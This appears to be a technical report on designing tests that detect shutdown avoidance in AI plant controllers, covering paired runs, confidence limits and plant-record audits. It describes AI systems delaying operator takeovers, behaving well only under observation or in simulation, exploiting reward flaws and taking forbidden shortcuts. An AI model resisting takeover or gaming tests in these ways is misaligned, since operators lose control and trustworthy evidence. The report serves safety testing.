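For offline RL, the records must include some hold requests for the algorithm to learn from. Researchers could generate these records with a controller that requests a hold at random in a few per cent of steps. The two versions of each RL controller should start training from the same random seed. Both versions of every controller should then run with the same feeds, disturbances and takeover times.

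### Varying the warning, the horizon and the price

In half of the runs, the controller receives a warning before the takeover, such as a countdown for an RL policy or a message for a language model. In the other half, it receives none. A controller that uses the hold only after a warning is responding to the approaching takeover, whereas one that uses it equally often with or without a warning has acquired a habit that happens to delay takeovers.

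The test can measure how much reward the controller will give up for the hold. Suppose a unit makes a tonne of product every five minutes, and the controller earns a point for each tonne. If a takeover ends the reward, delaying it by an hour is worth 12 points without discounting. The earlier formulas give 11.4 points at γ = 0.99, 7.2 at γ = 0.9 and 3 for a controller that looks only three steps ahead. The delay is worth nothing in the neutral version.

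If using the hold immediately loses five tonnes, the two controllers with discount factors gain by using it just before a takeover that would reduce their reward, but the controller with the three-step look-ahead does not. If it loses nine tonnes, only the controller with γ = 0.99 gains. Repeating the test with losses of different sizes shows whether a controller's behaviour matches its horizon. If a controller gave up 20 tonnes to delay the takeover by an hour, it would lose more reward than the delay could gain, so something other than its reward must have caused the delay.

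If the supervisor is a language model, researchers can vary the deadline in its instructions, setting a target for the shift in some runs and for the next 20 days in others. They should also give the model a way to verify the operator's request, so that they don't mistake doubt about whether the request is genuine for shutdown avoidance. Providing a way to verify requests usually improved compliance in ShutdownMod.

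### Measuring avoidance

The main measure is the difference between the two versions:

D = P(hold | takeover costs reward) − P(hold | takeover is neutral)

where P is the share of runs in which the controller uses the hold. Suppose that in 300 pairs, the hold is used only in the costly version in 24 pairs and only in the neutral version in six. Then D is (24 − 6)/300, or six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 9.5 points. Pairs in which both versions used the hold, or neither did, cancel out.

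The other measure is how much production the controller sacrifices to delay the takeover. Researchers run each case again with the hold disabled and compare output up to the planned takeover time. This also works for a controller that delays by disturbing a level, which doesn't reduce output by a fixed amount. The total number of delays matters too, because a controller that holds equally often in both versions still makes operators wait.

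Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) use a different measure for agents that can press buttons to lengthen a game. As Thorstad describes it, their Neutrality score is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each available game length. Such an agent has no preference for a longer game, but it would delay half the time when choosing between an immediate stop and a delayed one. A plant operator would want an agent that has no preference for delay and also very rarely delays.

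### Checking that the test works

A PID loop is the null case because it receives no reward, so it must behave identically under both reward settings when the disturbances are the same. Any difference would mean that the reward setting had accidentally changed the plant or the takeover. Learning controllers need a further check, because two training runs can produce different policies by chance. Researchers can train pairs under the same conditions, changing only the random seed, to measure the difference that chance alone produces.

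The test also needs a controller that is known to avoid stops. Researchers can train one with a bonus for every delay and confirm that the test detects it. They should also include less obvious cases, such as a controller that delays only occasionally or only through the tank level. Without such cases, researchers who find no delays could be using a test that isn't sensitive enough to detect them.

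*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that includes paired comparisons, a null test and known positive cases. The method also sets limits in advance below which a difference does not count as meaningful. For example, a plant's engineers could decide before testing to treat any difference under one percentage point as equivalent to zero.

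### What zero delays can establish

If a controller never delays a takeover in *n* independent runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the failure rate at which *n* successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time. It is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so the limit is about 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the formula for false alarms in detecting AI-written text and calculates that getting below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases.

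Researchers have to fix the number of runs beforehand, because stopping when the results look good would invalidate the limit. They also shouldn't rely on the common bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that a sample of only zeros gives a bootstrap interval from zero to zero, which would suggest certainty no matter how few runs there were.

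The limit also depends on how well the test detects delays. When a study finds no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the test finds only 80% of the delays by a controller trained to avoid stops, and other controllers' delays are no harder to detect, a limit of 1% on detected delays becomes a limit of about 1.25% on all delays.

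Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A fixed policy without randomness always gives the same response to the same readings, so 300 runs that start from the same state with the same disturbances are one run repeated 300 times. Small changes in the weather or feed help only if they put the controller in meaningfully different situations.

Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 plant situations with ten slight variations of each. If the variations always gave the same result, there would be only 30 independent cases, and the limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs in the same situation, the effective number is

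300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

which gives a limit of about 5%. This problem also affects tests of language models. *evalci* (2026) cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple after allowing for repeated samples of the same item. Biyani and colleagues allowed for it by resampling whole tasks and keeping all the responses to each one together.

Testing one policy also reveals little about the training method, because another random seed might produce a policy that avoids stops even if the first never does in 3,000 runs. If a supplier trained 20 policies separately and none avoided stops, the upper limit on the share of policies that do would still be about 14%. The experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* used 20 seeds for each algorithm but discarded the worst-performing quarter to reduce variation. A safety test should keep every seed, because an unusual seed may produce the policy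 that avoids stops.

### Interpreting the results

The table gives the likeliest reading of each pattern, assuming that the PID loop showed no difference between versions.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More delays when takeover costs reward | The cost of being stopped influences the controller |
| Equally many delays in both versions | Another cause, such as caution, habit or finishing a step |
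| More delays when takeover is neutral | An error in the reward, such as a negative score that a takeover ends |
| No delays, and the test detected the trained avoider | Delays are rare for this version in these situations |
| No delays, and the test missed the trained avoider | The test was too insensitive to support a conclusion |

A difference in an online RL controller would show that training can produce avoidance in a realistic process, as it did on the grids. It would not show that the controller could delay a takeover in a real plant, where it may have no equivalent of a hold request, but it would give engineers a strong reason to make sure the controller never gets one. The supplier could also change how training counts takeovers, then repeat the test.

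An RL policy trained without takeovers should show no difference. If it did show one, the current explanation of how such policies learn avoidance would be incomplete, and researchers would have to look for another source. For example, the simulator might have ended training runs whenever a level moved too far, which would teach the policy to respond to something that resembles a takeover.

For a language model, the next step would be to rewrite the instructions to give a takeover priority over the target. If the difference disappeared, unclear instructions would be the likely cause, as in Google DeepMind's experiments. The model may also lack a good alternative to delaying. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the proper way of completing three tasks, and the models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the models had an approved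 way to report that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. A plant supervisor could likewise have a way to tell the operator that a cooling step is unfinished, and the operator would decide whether to wait.

Delays that are equally common in both versions can still be dangerous, because an operator dealing with a leak needs control of the valves immediately, whatever the cause of the delay.

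### Could a controller behave well only in the test?

A controller may behave differently when it can tell it is in a simulator. Another task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Langlois and Everitt produced a more worrying case. Their agent could perform a task in reality or in a simulation, and could either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and intervened if the policy exploited the flaw there. One training method, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, produced a policy in all 100 runs that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The policy learned to do this without any concept of a test, because passing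 the simulation increased its reward.

A supplier that retrained its controllers until they passed the shutdown test could create the same problem. It should therefore keep some test situations out of development and use them only for a final check. Realistic sensor noise, missing readings and routine handovers would make the simulation harder for a controller to distinguish from the real plant.

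Researchers can also look for signs in a language model's writing that it recognises the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear mentions of a possible test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but they caution that a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also tell the model in some runs that it is in a simulator, then compare the number of delays with the other runs. If telling it makes a large difference, its good behaviour in the other runs is weaker evidence about how it would behave in a real plant.

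### Missing access and changing models

The simulator can test only the ways of delaying a takeover that researchers put into it. A supervisor in a real plant might be able to message the night shift or edit a maintenance schedule, and a controller that didn't use the hold request in the simulator might use one of those instead. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes more generally that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence.

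Engineers can narrow this gap by copying the plant's interface into the simulator, including every signal, file and message channel the AI can use. Before the test, a security team could log in with the AI's permissions and try to delay a takeover. Engineers should add any method the team finds to the simulator, unless they can remove the access it depends on.

Engineers could then repeat part of the test on real equipment. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes experiments with an RL guidance system on a methanol distillation plant that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators. The site also has a simulator of the plant. If training at a facility like this included taking control from the AI, engineers could compare simulated handovers with real ones.

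Updates are a separate problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a provider can change a model's behaviour over time. RL controllers can change too. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) proposes training a policy in simulation and then letting it continue to learn on the real plant, so its test result would start to go out of date as soon as it began work.

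Engineers should record the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions with each result, and repeat the test when any of them changes. For a controller that learns continuously, they can test saved copies at regular intervals and install only those that pass.

The test needs a manageable amount of computing. Suppose a language model makes a decision every five simulated minutes for two hours, and each decision takes 30 seconds. A run then takes 12 minutes, and 3,000 pairs of runs take 1,200 hours, or one day with 50 runs at a time. Small RL policies would probably be much faster. Building and checking enough different plant situations would take more work than running the test.

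### Looking for avoidance in plant records

Plants that already use AI could look for the same behaviour in their records. Scheduled handovers are a good place to start because their timing doesn't depend on how well the controller is doing. Engineers can compare the half hour before each one with similar periods when no handover was due. They would look for levels moving out of the range that allows a handover, unusual set-point changes, and messages asking operators to wait. The records should also show how long each handover took from the operator's command until the fallback had control.

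Ordinary preparation for a handover can look like shutdown avoidance. Operators may lower the feed or adjust a tank before they take over, and shift changes happen at the same times every day. If the tank level becomes just as unsteady before operators take over from a conventional controller as it does before they take over from the AI, the cause is probably the operators' preparations or the time of day.

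Suppose a plant has records of 200 scheduled AI handovers. The level left its permitted range shortly before 12 of them, and during 10 of 200 comparison periods. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5 to 5.5 points. These records could rule out a large effect but not a small one. The BCOOLER trials included about 90 planned stops. If engineers had checked every stop and found no delay, the 95% upper limit on the rate of delays would have been about 3%, assuming the stops were independent.

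Another weakness of historical records is that the AI may have had no way of knowing when a handover was due. Engineers could control this by telling the AI the time in advance for a randomly chosen half of scheduled handovers, while operators followed the same routine for all of them. If the level became unsteady only before the announced handovers, the operators' preparations and the time of day could not explain it.
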